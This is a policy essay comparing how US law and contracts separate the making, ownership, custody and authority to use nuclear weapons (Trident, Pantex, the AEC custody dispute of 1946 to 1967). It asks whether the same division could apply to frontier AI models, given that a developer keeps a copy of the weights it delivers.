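# Private production and state custody of weapons, and whether AI models can be divided the same way

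## Making, holding and being allowed to use a weapon

Lockheed Martin, a private company, builds the Trident II D5, a ballistic missile that carries nuclear warheads and is launched from American submarines. The United States government owns the missile, and only the president may order a nuclear launch. For much of the American arsenal, contractors likewise build the missiles, bombers and submarines and run the laboratories that design the warheads, while the state keeps the finished weapons. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), some people cite this arrangement as evidence that private companies can build a militarily decisive technology and leave control of it to the state. Others answer that the comparison fails because a company that delivers an AI model can keep a working copy.

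The Trident contracts illustrate this division. In *FY25 Trident II (D5) Missile Production & Deployed Systems Support* (2024), Strategic Systems Programs, the Navy office in charge of the missile, announced a contract with Lockheed Martin to make missiles, process them in the field and develop support equipment. Lockheed Martin (2026) later reported an $850 million contract modification to update the design, which should keep the missile effective into the 2040s and beyond. Under the default rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Transfer of title and risk of loss* (2025), the government becomes the owner of goods when it formally accepts them, wherever they are, unless the contract sets an earlier date. A finished missile can therefore belong to the Navy while it is still in the contractor's building.

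Lockheed Martin has no say in whether nuclear weapons are launched. The president can order their use without anyone's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The Service treats this power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948.

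### Six roles

Everyday talk about who "has" a weapon runs together several things that the Trident case pulls apart:

- Production is designing and making a weapon, or training a model, whoever owns the result.
- Ownership is legal title to the thing.
- Possession is having it physically in one's care, with or without a legal right to it.
- Custody is legal responsibility for keeping a weapon and deciding who may reach it.
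- Authority to use is the legal right to order its use.
- Ability to use is the practical power to make it work, with or without authority.

These roles are spread very widely for a nuclear warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for warheads, oversees their design and production, and contractors do much of the handling. The security standard in the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) covers work on nuclear explosives by both the department and its contractors, so a contractor's employee may work on a weapon that the employer has never owned. The NNSA then transports the warhead to the armed forces. From that point, the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has custody for most of the warhead's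 life, according to its *Nuclear Surety*. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines custody as responsibility for controlling and moving nuclear weapons and their components, and for access to them.

Engineers have also separated having a weapon from being able to use it. A submarine crew has missiles on board but cannot launch one without a code sent from outside the boat after the president has authorized use. Crews of land-based missiles and heavy bombers also depend on outside codes. Some weapons have a permissive action link, a device that blocks arming or launching until someone enters the right code, and some have a system that destroys critical parts when it senses tampering. The Department of Defense notes that not every weapon has every feature. It does not promise that prevention will always work, and in the 2024 instruction it defines "prevent"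 as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur. Under this arrangement, the president can authorize a launch but does not hold the missile, the crew holds the missile but not the code, and the company that built the missile has no authority, missile or code after delivery.

SIG Sauer won a ten-year contract in April 2022 to make the M7 rifle, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Manager Soldier Lethality Announces Type Classification Approval* (2025). People who sign for Army equipment take what the U.S. Army's *Hand Receipt Files* (2008) calls "temporary custody" of government property. Orders govern when a soldier may shoot, but the rifle needs no code, so anyone who picks it up with ammunition can fire it. The Army therefore has to rely on training, locked storage and punishment.

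The rifle's maker, on the other hand, matters little from day to day once the Army has the gun. By June 2026 production had moved to a shorter carbine, the XM8, and the Army had bought no M7s since the start of the fiscal year in October, as Schogol (2026), in *Army says M7 'production line has changed to the XM8' carbine*, reported. The M7 stayed in service all the same. (Spare parts and repairs are another matter, and SIG Sauer said it stood ready to provide support.)

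A military that rents a satellite service depends on the supplier for as long as it uses the service. Starlink is a communications network that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, builds, owns and runs. In the war against Iran, American forces used it to guide LUCAS drones, cheap aircraft that dive into their targets. Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, reported that within weeks of the first bombing, SpaceX executives told Pentagon officials that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a connection worth closer to $25,000. The Pentagon had the drones and the authority to strike with them, but SpaceX could reopen the price in the middle of a war because it owned the satellites.

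A supplier can also switch the service off. Musk ordered employees to cut Starlink over parts of Ukraine in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to help them aim struggled. Reuters relied on three people familiar with the command, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). SpaceX called the account inaccurate, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

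The 2022 order therefore remains contested, but later events clearly show the dependence behind it. In October 2026, *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reported complaints from American allies who pay for the service and expect it to work. By December, armed forces were looking for alternatives because of limits Musk had set on satellite communications, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). *Who Holds the Switch?* (Lunić, 2026) goes further, arguing that private companies' dominance of this technology is upending governments' control of their own militaries.

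That may be right, but the power is narrow. SpaceX can stop a drone by cutting its link, but that does not by itself let the company aim one. For AI, the power to withhold a system and the ability to use it need separate treatment because a developer can have both.

### Sites that the state owns and companies run

Some weapons contractors work at sites they do not own. At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site, the state owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a private or university body supplies the staff and managers. The model dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. Congress continued the model after the war through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O)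 Contracts*. Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen laboratories are GOCO sites, by the count in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*.

All three nuclear weapons laboratories belong to that group. According to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the government defines what it needs, pays for the work and owns the facilities, while the contractor operates them and works with the government on solutions. They work under a management and operating (M&O) contract, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Definition* describes as a contract for running an establishment that the government owns or controls and that wholly or mainly serves major programs of the contracting agency.

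Because the government owns the site, it can replace the company that runs it. Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, began under a subsidiary of Western Electric. Lockheed Martin owned the operating company from 1993 to 2017, and a Honeywell subsidiary has run the laboratory since then. An AI equivalent would be a data center that the state owns and a company staffs, where the trained model stays when the company leaves.

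### What an AI developer makes

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. *AI Model Weights*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that the output depends on a very long list of numbers inside the model, called its weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model a great many examples and measures how far each output is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes the result as essentially one particular configuration of billions of values.

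Running a model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it, and SecurityWeek treats the two as the basic stages of an AI system. To run a model, software loads the finished weights onto chips, takes in a user's request and computes a response, normally without changing the weights. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of data, computing power and skill, but anyone who has the weights can run it with suitable software and enough chips, without repeating that work. In terms of the six roles, training is production and running is use.

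Weights are data, and copying them leaves the original intact. Technically's *Model weights* says, "Copy the numbers and you've copied the thing." The recipient can run the model and train it further, but usually does not get the original training data or the code used to produce the model. A customer with a complete set of weights may therefore still need the developer to make the next version.

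A military customer can obtain a model in at least two ways. The developer can run the model on machines it controls and answer the customer's requests over a network, much as SpaceX sells connections. Or it can keep the original and install a copy of the model's weights, called a delivered copy, on systems the customer owns or contracts for. In their litigation, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dispute how much control the developer has over a delivered copy.

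### The dispute in premises

The objection to private development of the most powerful models runs as follows:

1. Some AI models are, or soon will be, militarily decisive.
2. A company that makes a militarily decisive thing holds decisive military power.
3. No private company should hold decisive military power.
4. Therefore no private company should make such models.

The reply draws on the nuclear case:

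5. Private contractors make nuclear missiles and run the laboratories that design nuclear warheads, and these weapons are militarily decisive.
6. Those contractors do not hold decisive military power, because the state owns the weapons, keeps custody of them and controls both the authority and the ability to use them.
7. Therefore making a decisive weapon does not by itself give a company decisive military power, and premise 2 is false.
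8. Therefore a private company could make decisive models under state control, provided the state divided the roles in the same way.

The rejoinder attacks that proviso:

9. A missile builder hands over the missile. An AI developer that hands over a copy of the weights keeps the original.
10. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model.
11. Therefore the developer keeps the ability to use the weapon after delivery, whatever the contract provides about ownership and authority.
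12. Therefore the nuclear division of roles, which depends on the maker giving up the weapon, does not carry over to models.

One good counterexample would defeat the claim that making a weapon means holding its power, and nuclear weapons look like one. How well they serve depends on whether the contractors who make them are as powerless in practice as they are on paper. Contractors keep the skilled staff and the know-how, and a state that cannot replace them may find its legal rights hard to exercise. Even a perfect counterexample would show only that production and power can be separated for some weapons, which leaves open whether they can be separated for AI models.

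Nobody disputes the rejoinder's premise that computers copy files, but its inference from running a model to holding military power is weaker. A model on a company's servers has no missiles attached and no access to classified targeting data, and it would be of little use for many military purposes without them. For other purposes, such as breaking into computer networks, the model and an internet connection might be most of what an attacker needs. How much the retained copy matters therefore depends on the use, and the general claim that whoever has the weights has the weapon is too broad.

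The rejoinder would not save the original objection even if every step were correct. Someone could accept all of it and still conclude that the state should take custody of the weights, perhaps at a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site, and let companies continue training the models. A developer that gave up its copy would not lose all its leverage, because the customer might still depend on it for the next model, as armed forces depend on SpaceX for a satellite signal.

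Whether a company *should* hold decisive power (premise 3) is a moral and political judgment that no contract or technical test can settle. Evidence can help answer which of the six roles a state and a developer can separate in the case of a model, and which of those roles matter for control. For example, a state could own every weight and still be unable to stop someone else from running them.

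## What US law and contracts say about nuclear weapons

Private companies and universities did much of the work of building the first atomic bombs. Congress let them continue that work in peacetime but gave the state ownership of nearly everything they worked on. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that took over the bomb program in 1947. Section 9 directed the president to transfer to the AEC the government's atomic weapons and weapon parts, fissionable material, production plants, patents, drawings and technical information. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* rewrote the law and remains in force with many amendments. The AEC closed in 1975, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is now responsible for its weapons work.

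### The bar on private weapons

Under section 6(b) of the 1946 act, nobody could "manufacture, produce, transfer, or acquire" an atomic weapon without the AEC's authorization. The list omits "possess," but section 5(a)(3) narrowed that gap by prohibiting unauthorized possession of fissionable material, which every atomic bomb needs.

In section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress added possession to the list of prohibited acts involving nuclear weapons and exempted only activity authorized under section 91. That section allows the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to produce weapons, but only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president may also direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the Department of Defense, or authorize the department to make or acquire them itself. Section 11(n) defines a "person" to include companies, universities and every government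 agency other than the AEC. The ban therefore applied to the Army as well as General Electric until the president acted, which contributed to a long dispute between civilian and military officials over custody.

Section 92 is now in the U.S. Code under the title *The Public Health and Welfare*. In 2004 Congress extended the ban to conduct outside the United States and to knowingly participating in a weapon's development, using a weapon, or possessing one and threatening to use it. A 2023 amendment added a fine of up to $1,000 for deliberately blocking a government courier's vehicle carrying a weapon or its components. The Code still requires the president to consent to production each year.

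A company can apply for a license to run a nuclear reactor, but no license exists for nuclear weapons. A contractor may lawfully handle such a weapon only as part of the government's weapons program.

### Fissile material and the change of 1964

American nuclear law separated possession from ownership at the outset. Section 5(a)(2) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) title to all plutonium and enriched uranium. The AEC could let a private producer "retain possession" of such material, but "no person shall have any title" to it. The AEC also had to limit what it distributed so that no recipient could obtain enough for a bomb.

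Congress kept that separation in 1954. Section 52 made all "special nuclear material", the new name for plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the United States. Section 53 let the AEC license companies and laboratories to hold it, on condition that the government kept title and that no user could build a weapon. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, section 108 allowed the AEC to order the material back and to enter plants to recover it.

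State ownership ended ten years later. In *Public Law 88-489* (1964), the U.S. Congress repealed section 52, gave up the title that the government held under that section alone, and let the AEC license private parties to own special nuclear material. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it the most significant amendment to atomic energy law since 1954 and linked it to the growth of nuclear power. Under the new law, the AEC could supply fuel to power reactor operators only by sale after 1970, and their existing leases had to end by mid-1973.

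The government kept much of its control despite the change of ownership. Owning the material still required a license, and the AEC gained a general power to requisition or condemn it, with compensation. Section 20 preserved the government's existing authority to regulate the material and the plants that made or used it, and Congress did not change the ban on private nuclear weapons.

This history counts against the idea that a state must own a dangerous thing to control it. However, physics made control easier in this case. Most power reactors run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, so a company that owned the fuel was still far from having a weapon.

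### Restricted Data

A company's engineers still know how to build a bomb after the company hands it over. Congress dealt with this through a category called Restricted Data. Section 11(r) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in the category until the government removes it. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or whether an official has stamped it secret, so lawyers often describe nuclear weapons information as "born secret".

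Section 10 of the 1946 act required contractors to agree in writing to keep each employee away from restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty and the AEC had approved access. Anyone who passed the data on with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation faced up to 20 years in prison. If the intent was to injure the United States and the jury recommended it, the sentence could be life imprisonment or death. Section 11 ended patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, so no company could hold a legal monopoly on part of a bomb.

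Restricted Data is the closest parallel in nuclear law to model weights, because its maker can deliver a copy and still keep one. Congress could not make contractors forget what they knew, so it controlled who could learn the information and punished disclosure. But a bomb design cannot be made into a weapon without fissile material, which the state controlled separately. Model weights also need chips and software to run, though a leading AI developer already has both.

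### The terms of an M&O contract

Contractor operation helped the Manhattan Project recruit people. In *GOCO History in DOE*, Davis, a former deputy secretary of energy, wrote that hiring the managers, scientists and engineers would probably have been nearly impossible, even in wartime, if they had needed to become government employees. The advantage persists because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) notes, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply at contractor-run research centers.

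One of the newest contracts covers Pantex, a plant near Amarillo, Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear warheads. NNSA selected PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC to run the plant (NNSA, 2024). The company, which consists of BWXT Technical Services Group, Fluor Federal Services, the security company SOC and the Texas A&M University System, took over on November 1, 2024 (Pantex, 2024).

The government owns the site. Under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. 89233224CNA000004*, the company provides the people, equipment, materials and services that the government does not furnish. The contract also contains standard clauses on records and data, which in their usual form give the government ownership of most records of the work and of technical data and software first produced under the contract. A similar clause in an AI contract could make the weights government property as soon as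 the company trained the model.

The government also sets the mission, through a statement of work and a yearly evaluation plan. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, laboratory employees decide how best to carry out the research. In practice, this division of responsibility shifts. Staff and managers at all three weapons laboratories told the National Academies committee that NNSA had come to specify tasks as it would for an ordinary contractor, while NNSA described its approach as "eyes on and hands off".

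Employees work for the contractor, but in practice they stay at the site when the contractor changes. Edwards (2024) reported that PanTeXas Deterrence had to offer jobs to all existing employees needed for the work and take over sponsorship of their benefit plan. The Pantex contract has a separate clause on key personnel. Under such clauses, a contractor normally needs the government's consent to replace its most senior managers at a site.

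The government bears most of the liability. It reimburses the company's allowable costs, and under a nuclear hazards indemnity it must cover the company's liability to the public for a nuclear accident, within limits set by statute. Another indemnity covers unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. However, a conditional payment clause can reduce the company's fee after serious failures in safety or security.

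That fee has a fixed part and an award part that depends on performance. A National Academies committee reported in 2013 that the annual fee was about $60 million at Los Alamos, $40 million at Livermore and $25 million at Sandia. At Livermore, 70 percent of the fee depended on performance. Los Alamos had received $1.68 billion from the Energy Department for science and engineering in fiscal year 2010, so its fee was small relative to its budget. The committee found no evidence that managers had distorted the science to earn a larger award.

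Only the government can readily end the arrangement. The standard termination clause lets it end the contract for default or because doing so is in the government's interest, and a stop-work clause lets it halt the work in the meantime. The Pantex contract runs for five years, to October 31, 2029, and the government has three options to extend it by five years each. The company has no matching right to end the contract early. When a contract ends, the usual security clause requires the contractor to turn over any classified matter and special nuclear material in its possession.

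The department's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* for Pantex also marks the contract as a rated order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must put such orders ahead of ordinary commercial work when the two conflict. The government can therefore steer private production for the plant without owning the suppliers.

### The current operators

Six laboratories and plants do most of the work on US warheads:

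| Site | Main work on warheads | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear design; plutonium cores | Triad National Security (Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M) |
| Livermore | Nuclear design | Lawrence Livermore National Security (Bechtel, University of California and others) |
| Sandia | Engineering of non-nuclear parts | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (Honeywell) |
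| Pantex | Assembly, dismantlement, high explosives | PanTeXas Deterrence (BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M) |
| Y-12 | Uranium parts | Consolidated Nuclear Security (a group led by Bechtel) |
| Kansas City | Manufacture of non-nuclear parts | Honeywell Federal Manufacturing & Technologies |

The first contract term at Pantex covers all of 2026. The other five entries describe 2024, and some of those contracts may have gone to other companies since. The Texas A&M University System named the members of Triad in June 2024, and NNSA's *Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for fiscal 2024 covered Consolidated Nuclear Security at both Y-12 and Pantex, before the new company took over Pantex.

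Some organizations appear on the list more than once. Texas A&M has a share in running a design laboratory and the assembly plant, and Honeywell runs both the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts and the factory that makes most of them. No company on the list owns a warhead, but the government chooses its contractors from a small group.

### From a drawing to a submarine

Many organizations help make a single nuclear weapon, such as the W88, a warhead that the Navy carries on Trident II missiles. Los Alamos designed the nuclear explosive, and Sandia was responsible for engineering most of the non-nuclear parts, including those that arm and fire it. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, another government site run by a contractor, made the original plutonium cores, and Los Alamos later made a small number of replacements. Uranium parts come from Y-12 and most non-nuclear parts from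 Kansas City. Workers at Pantex assemble the parts with high explosive, and federal couriers then drive the warhead to the Navy.

| Stage | Owner | Who physically has it | Who may order its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Government owns the design data | Laboratory contractors' employees | No weapon exists yet |
| Parts | Government | Plant and laboratory contractors' employees | No complete weapon exists yet |
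| Assembly at Pantex | Government | PanTeXas Deterrence's employees | The president; nobody at Pantex |
| Road transport | Government | Federal couriers | The president; not the couriers |
| Military service | Government | Navy personnel | The president; the crew carries out the order |

Possession of a warhead changes several times along this path, but ownership and authority stay the same. Legal custody passes from the Energy Department to the military at delivery, and back if the warhead returns to Pantex for inspection, repair or dismantlement.

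Contractor employees at Pantex physically hold complete nuclear weapons. NNSA's *Pantex Plant* lists dismantlement and work to extend warheads' lives among the plant's tasks, and both begin with an assembled weapon. The technicians who take it apart and the armed guards around them work for PanTeXas Deterrence, the company that runs the plant. The guards have long been employees of the plant's operator, and in 2007 more than 500 of them went on strike against the operator at the time.

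The state has therefore had legal custody of nuclear weapons in private possession for decades. This matters for the AI dispute because a common form of the objection treats a company's physical possession of a system as proof that the state lacks custody. That inference fails at Pantex, where a company's workers can have the weapon in front of them while the law gives the company no say over where it goes or what anyone does with it.

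Custody is easier for the state to keep at Pantex than it would be for AI models, though. The workers are inside a government plant, where federal officials write the rules and inspect for compliance, and a warhead that was taken would be missing from its place. An AI developer usually holds model weights in data centers that it owns or rents, and someone could take a copy while the original stayed there.

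### Missiles, bombers and ordinary munitions

Section 11(d) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines an "atomic weapon" narrowly. It excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device when that is "a separable and divisible part" of it, and the U.S. Code keeps this exclusion. A missile without its warhead, or a bomber without its bombs, is therefore not an atomic weapon in law, and a company may build either on its own premises.

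Companies build all the main delivery systems that way. Lockheed Martin makes the Trident II missile. Northrop Grumman builds the B-21 bomber and is developing the Sentinel, which is to replace the Air Force's land-based Minuteman III missiles. General Dynamics Electric Boat is the lead builder of the Columbia-class submarines, with HII's Newport News shipyard as its main partner. None of these companies needs to put a live nuclear warhead into what it builds, because the government adds the warheads later, under military custody.

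The submarine is a partial exception because its reactor runs on highly enriched uranium. Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the president authorize the Department of Defense to acquire reactors for military purposes, and section 110 lets the department's contractors use them without a license. A private shipyard can therefore have weapons-usable material inside an unfinished submarine, though not an atomic weapon.

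For most goods, title passes to the government on acceptance, as the Trident contracts illustrated. With expensive weapons, it often passes sooner. When the government makes progress payments, the standard clause gives it title to materials and unfinished work as the job proceeds, so it may already own a half-built missile in a contractor's factory.

A maker of ordinary munitions has more freedom. With the right federal licenses, a company can own and store the shells or guided bombs it has made before any government accepts them, and it can sell them to an approved foreign buyer if the US government does not take them. Its workers could in principle fire the weapons. The state tolerates this because a warehouse of shells does not give a company much military power without guns, crews and targets.

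Nuclear law depends on being able to separate a missile from its warhead, and Congress wrote that condition into the definition of an atomic weapon. Whether a powerful AI model is more like the missile without its warhead or the warhead depends on how the model is used, and so does the value of a retained copy.

### Britain's change of owner

Britain also had private companies manage its warhead program for almost three decades. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, makes and maintains the warheads for British Trident submarines, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in southern England. A private consortium took over its management in 1993, and a second replaced it in 2000 under a contract meant to last 25 years. By the end, Lockheed Martin, the American company that built the Trident missile, held 51 percent of the managing company, and Serco and Jacobs held the rest.

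The Ministry of Defence announced in November 2020 that it would end the arrangement early, and it took ownership of AWE on July 1, 2021. It said the change would simplify and strengthen its relationship with AWE. The ministry already owned the sites and the employees stayed with AWE, so the government did not have to move warheads or rebuild the workforce. Private companies continued as suppliers.

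Britain's experience shows that a state can take back the operation of a weapons plant without taking over the whole supply chain. The ministry gave mainly managerial reasons for the change, so it is weak evidence that private operation had put control of the warheads at risk. The change was easy because the consortium had nothing of its own to keep. An AI developer under a similar order, by contrast, would have to give up or delete its copies of the weights, and the government would need a way to confirm that it had.

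### Where the legal texts run out

According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act covers the manufacture of nuclear weapons and their delivery to the armed forces but contains no rule on their use, even though writers often cite it as the only formal statutory basis for the president's power to launch them. The statutes therefore do not settle where that power comes from.

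The right to replace a contractor also has a financial cost that isn't stated in any termination clause. NNSA told the National Academies that it had significantly raised the fees for Los Alamos and Livermore to attract industrial bidders. The University of California had run each laboratory for a fee of less than $10 million a year.

A reader can't tell from a legal prohibition how well guards, inspectors and locks enforce it. The penalties for leaking Restricted Data were severe from the start, but they applied only after a leak, when the information might already be abroad. Similarly, Section 91 of the 1954 act allowed the president to deliver weapons to the military without fixing when, how many or on what conditions, so someone who read only the act couldn't work out whether the AEC or the Air Force had the bombs.

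## How custody of the US nuclear stockpile moved, 1946 to the 1960s

The Army handed the Manhattan Project's weapons to the AEC in the last weeks of 1946. Until the spring of 1950, the AEC kept custody of every bomb and bomb part, except for short loans for military training. But the armed forces were planning a war in which they would drop those bombs, and the resulting dispute over custody lasted until 1967, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Officials compiled that history from the department's own records, and the released copy omits many of the numbers.

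The stockpile in dispute was small at first. In April 1947 the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that the country had about 13 bombs. None were assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, estimates that the United States would have needed weeks, at least, to launch an atomic attack.

### Why each side wanted the bombs

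In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the armed forces to the AEC, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them at all times. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. He also argued that civilian inspectors could find ways to improve the bombs, and believed soldiers could not.

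In the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, an acting secretary of defense argued more broadly that atomic weapons were "not basically different from other weapons". On this view, shared custody duplicated work and exposed war plans to people who had no need to see them.

Wellerstein doubts that the AEC wanted to keep custody only for the technical reasons it gave. He finds in Lilienthal's journals both a fear that the military was too eager to use the bomb and a wish to protect the AEC's independence.

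In May 1948 Brereton's former committee defined the custodian's duties as accounting for the weapons, guarding them, inspecting them, repairing them where it could, and making them available for military training and scientific study. These duties did not include deciding whether to use a weapon, so the two sides were not arguing over that authority. Truman decided in favor of the AEC that July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. He told the secretary of defense that he had considered public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world.

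### Eleven civilians and 500 soldiers

The AEC had won custody, but it relied on the military for much of the work. The military's role predated the AEC. In 1946, as civilian scientists left Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, formed an Army battalion to take over bomb assembly, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997* (2002). Under a 1949 agreement, military teams also inspected and maintained the stockpile while AEC staff supervised.

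At one storage site, Baker, the AEC had 11 people and the military about 500, including some 200 for security. The AEC had too few staff to run the sites alone and no plan to do so. At a meeting in March 1951, the AEC learned that the military had for some time been inspecting the entire stockpile, including the nuclear parts. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, called AEC custody "an empty concept" at the same meeting.

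Dean had a point, since 11 people could not have kept the bombs from 500. But legal custody could still slow the military down, as long as the soldiers followed the procedure. In an emergency, someone had to authorize the transfer and notify the AEC's custodians before the military could take over the weapons. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in both steps.

### A bomb in two parts

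Custody of early bombs could be physically divided because of their design. High explosive surrounded a removable capsule of plutonium or enriched uranium, and without the capsule the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. One organization could store the capsules while another held the rest of each bomb, known as the "non-nuclear assembly". In some later models, such as the Mark 5, the crew could insert the capsule during flight.

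Truman first used this division in June 1950, when he gave the military 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training. Later that year, with the Korean War under way, he let the military keep others overseas. In a crisis, aircraft would have to bring only the capsules from the United States, which would shorten the time to a first strike. From there, custody moved in steps:

| Year | What passed to the military | What the AEC kept |
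|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Non-nuclear assemblies for training, for bases in Britain and Guam, and for aircraft carriers | Every capsule |
| 1951 | A small number of capsules, which completed the weapons on Guam | Nearly all the capsules |
| 1953 | Capsules to match the assemblies on ships and at bases where Washington needed no other government's consent | The rest of the stockpile |
| 1955 | More weapons for bases at home and abroad | All weapons above 600 kilotons, and the reserve |
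| 1956 | A right to all finished weapons in a declared emergency | Custody until an emergency |
| 1959 | All weapons at military bases and on ships, whatever their size | Most of the central reserve |
| 1967 | All remaining finished weapons | No finished weapons |

Dean learned almost too late to comment on the 1951 transfer that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked for the weapons. He called the White House, but by the time he met Truman on April 6, Truman had already decided to approve the request. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* forwarded a short AEC account of the dispute to the White House's national security adviser in 1961. According to that account, Dean considered the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the stockpile.

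The AEC and the Defense Department give the same order for the main steps, which is useful evidence because the AEC lost the dispute. Wellerstein also gives that order, but this adds less because he relied on the department's history.

Under a general rule Truman approved in September 1952, the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons. The military would have custody of those overseas and as many at home as readiness required, and the AEC would keep the rest. Nobody had fixed how many weapons readiness required, and the number grew. By October 1954 the military's requests covered about 45 percent of the stockpile.

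### The AEC's custodians in uniform

The AEC agreed to give up custody of ordinary atomic weapons but resisted giving up hydrogen bombs. In August 1955 President Eisenhower let the military station large weapons at its bases and on its ships, but the AEC kept custody of any above 600 kilotons (roughly 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb). Civilian custodians therefore had to live on bomber bases and sail with the Navy. They kept the capsules in compartments that the AEC controlled, and nobody could insert one unless a custodian approved and was present. The custodians relied largely on military networks to communicate with their own agency.

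Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson objected to this arrangement in April 1956, complaining that a civilian on a warship, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. He suggested that military commanders act as the AEC's agents, since they could follow orders about atomic weapons as well as civilians could. The AEC accepted this for ships and transport in June 1956, and by February 1957 it applied wherever the military stationed the large weapons. The commanding officer of a bomber base now answered to the AEC for the bombs that the base would use in a war. The AEC still had legal custody but no longer had a separate custodian on site.

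Eisenhower also approved a faster emergency procedure in April 1956. A senior commander could declare a defense emergency in a message containing a secret code word. If the word matched the one that the AEC's custodian held, the custodian handed over the weapons without waiting for specific approval from the president. (The Defense Department dates the start of these rules to May 4, and the AEC's account gives June 1.)

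In February 1959, Eisenhower gave the military custody of the large weapons at bases and on ships, which brought its share of the stockpile to about 82 percent. His orders for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the AEC with less than 10 percent, according to the account that Belk forwarded. By Wellerstein's figures, the stockpile also grew from around 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953, all but a few dozen of them with the AEC, to some 18,000 when he left in 1961.

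The AEC tried once more to slow the process in February 1961, when its acting chairman delayed Eisenhower's last transfer order so that the new president, John F. Kennedy, could review it. Kennedy approved the order in May but withheld additional weapons for allied forces. Five years later the AEC itself proposed to give up its remaining weapons, which numbered about 1,800, or 6 percent of the stockpile. The change would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the final transfer on February 10, 1967, and the two agencies signed the agreement to carry it out on March 10 and March 20.

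### Sealed weapons

By the late 1950s designers were building the nuclear core permanently into new weapons, known as sealed-pit weapons, so the AEC could no longer keep a capsule in one room while the Air Force kept the bomb in another. The military wanted complete weapons because installing capsules took time. With the large bombs of 1956, ground crews had to put the capsule in its insertion mechanism before they loaded the bomb onto an aircraft. If a bomber fled a threatened base without its capsule, it had to land again before it could attack. Separate custody was even harder to arrange for long-range missiles, which had to be ready within minutes.

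Sealed weapons also created a risk that a severe accident could set off a nuclear explosion, which could not have happened with a bomb stored without its capsule. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, described years of work on this risk in a history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published.

Wellerstein finds no single decision behind the end of civilian custody. He warns against giving technology too much weight as a cause, because designers could have made weapons that suited separate custody if that had been the government's main concern. In his view, the designs partly reflected a change that was already under way. He also points to the worsening Cold War and to later AEC commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal.

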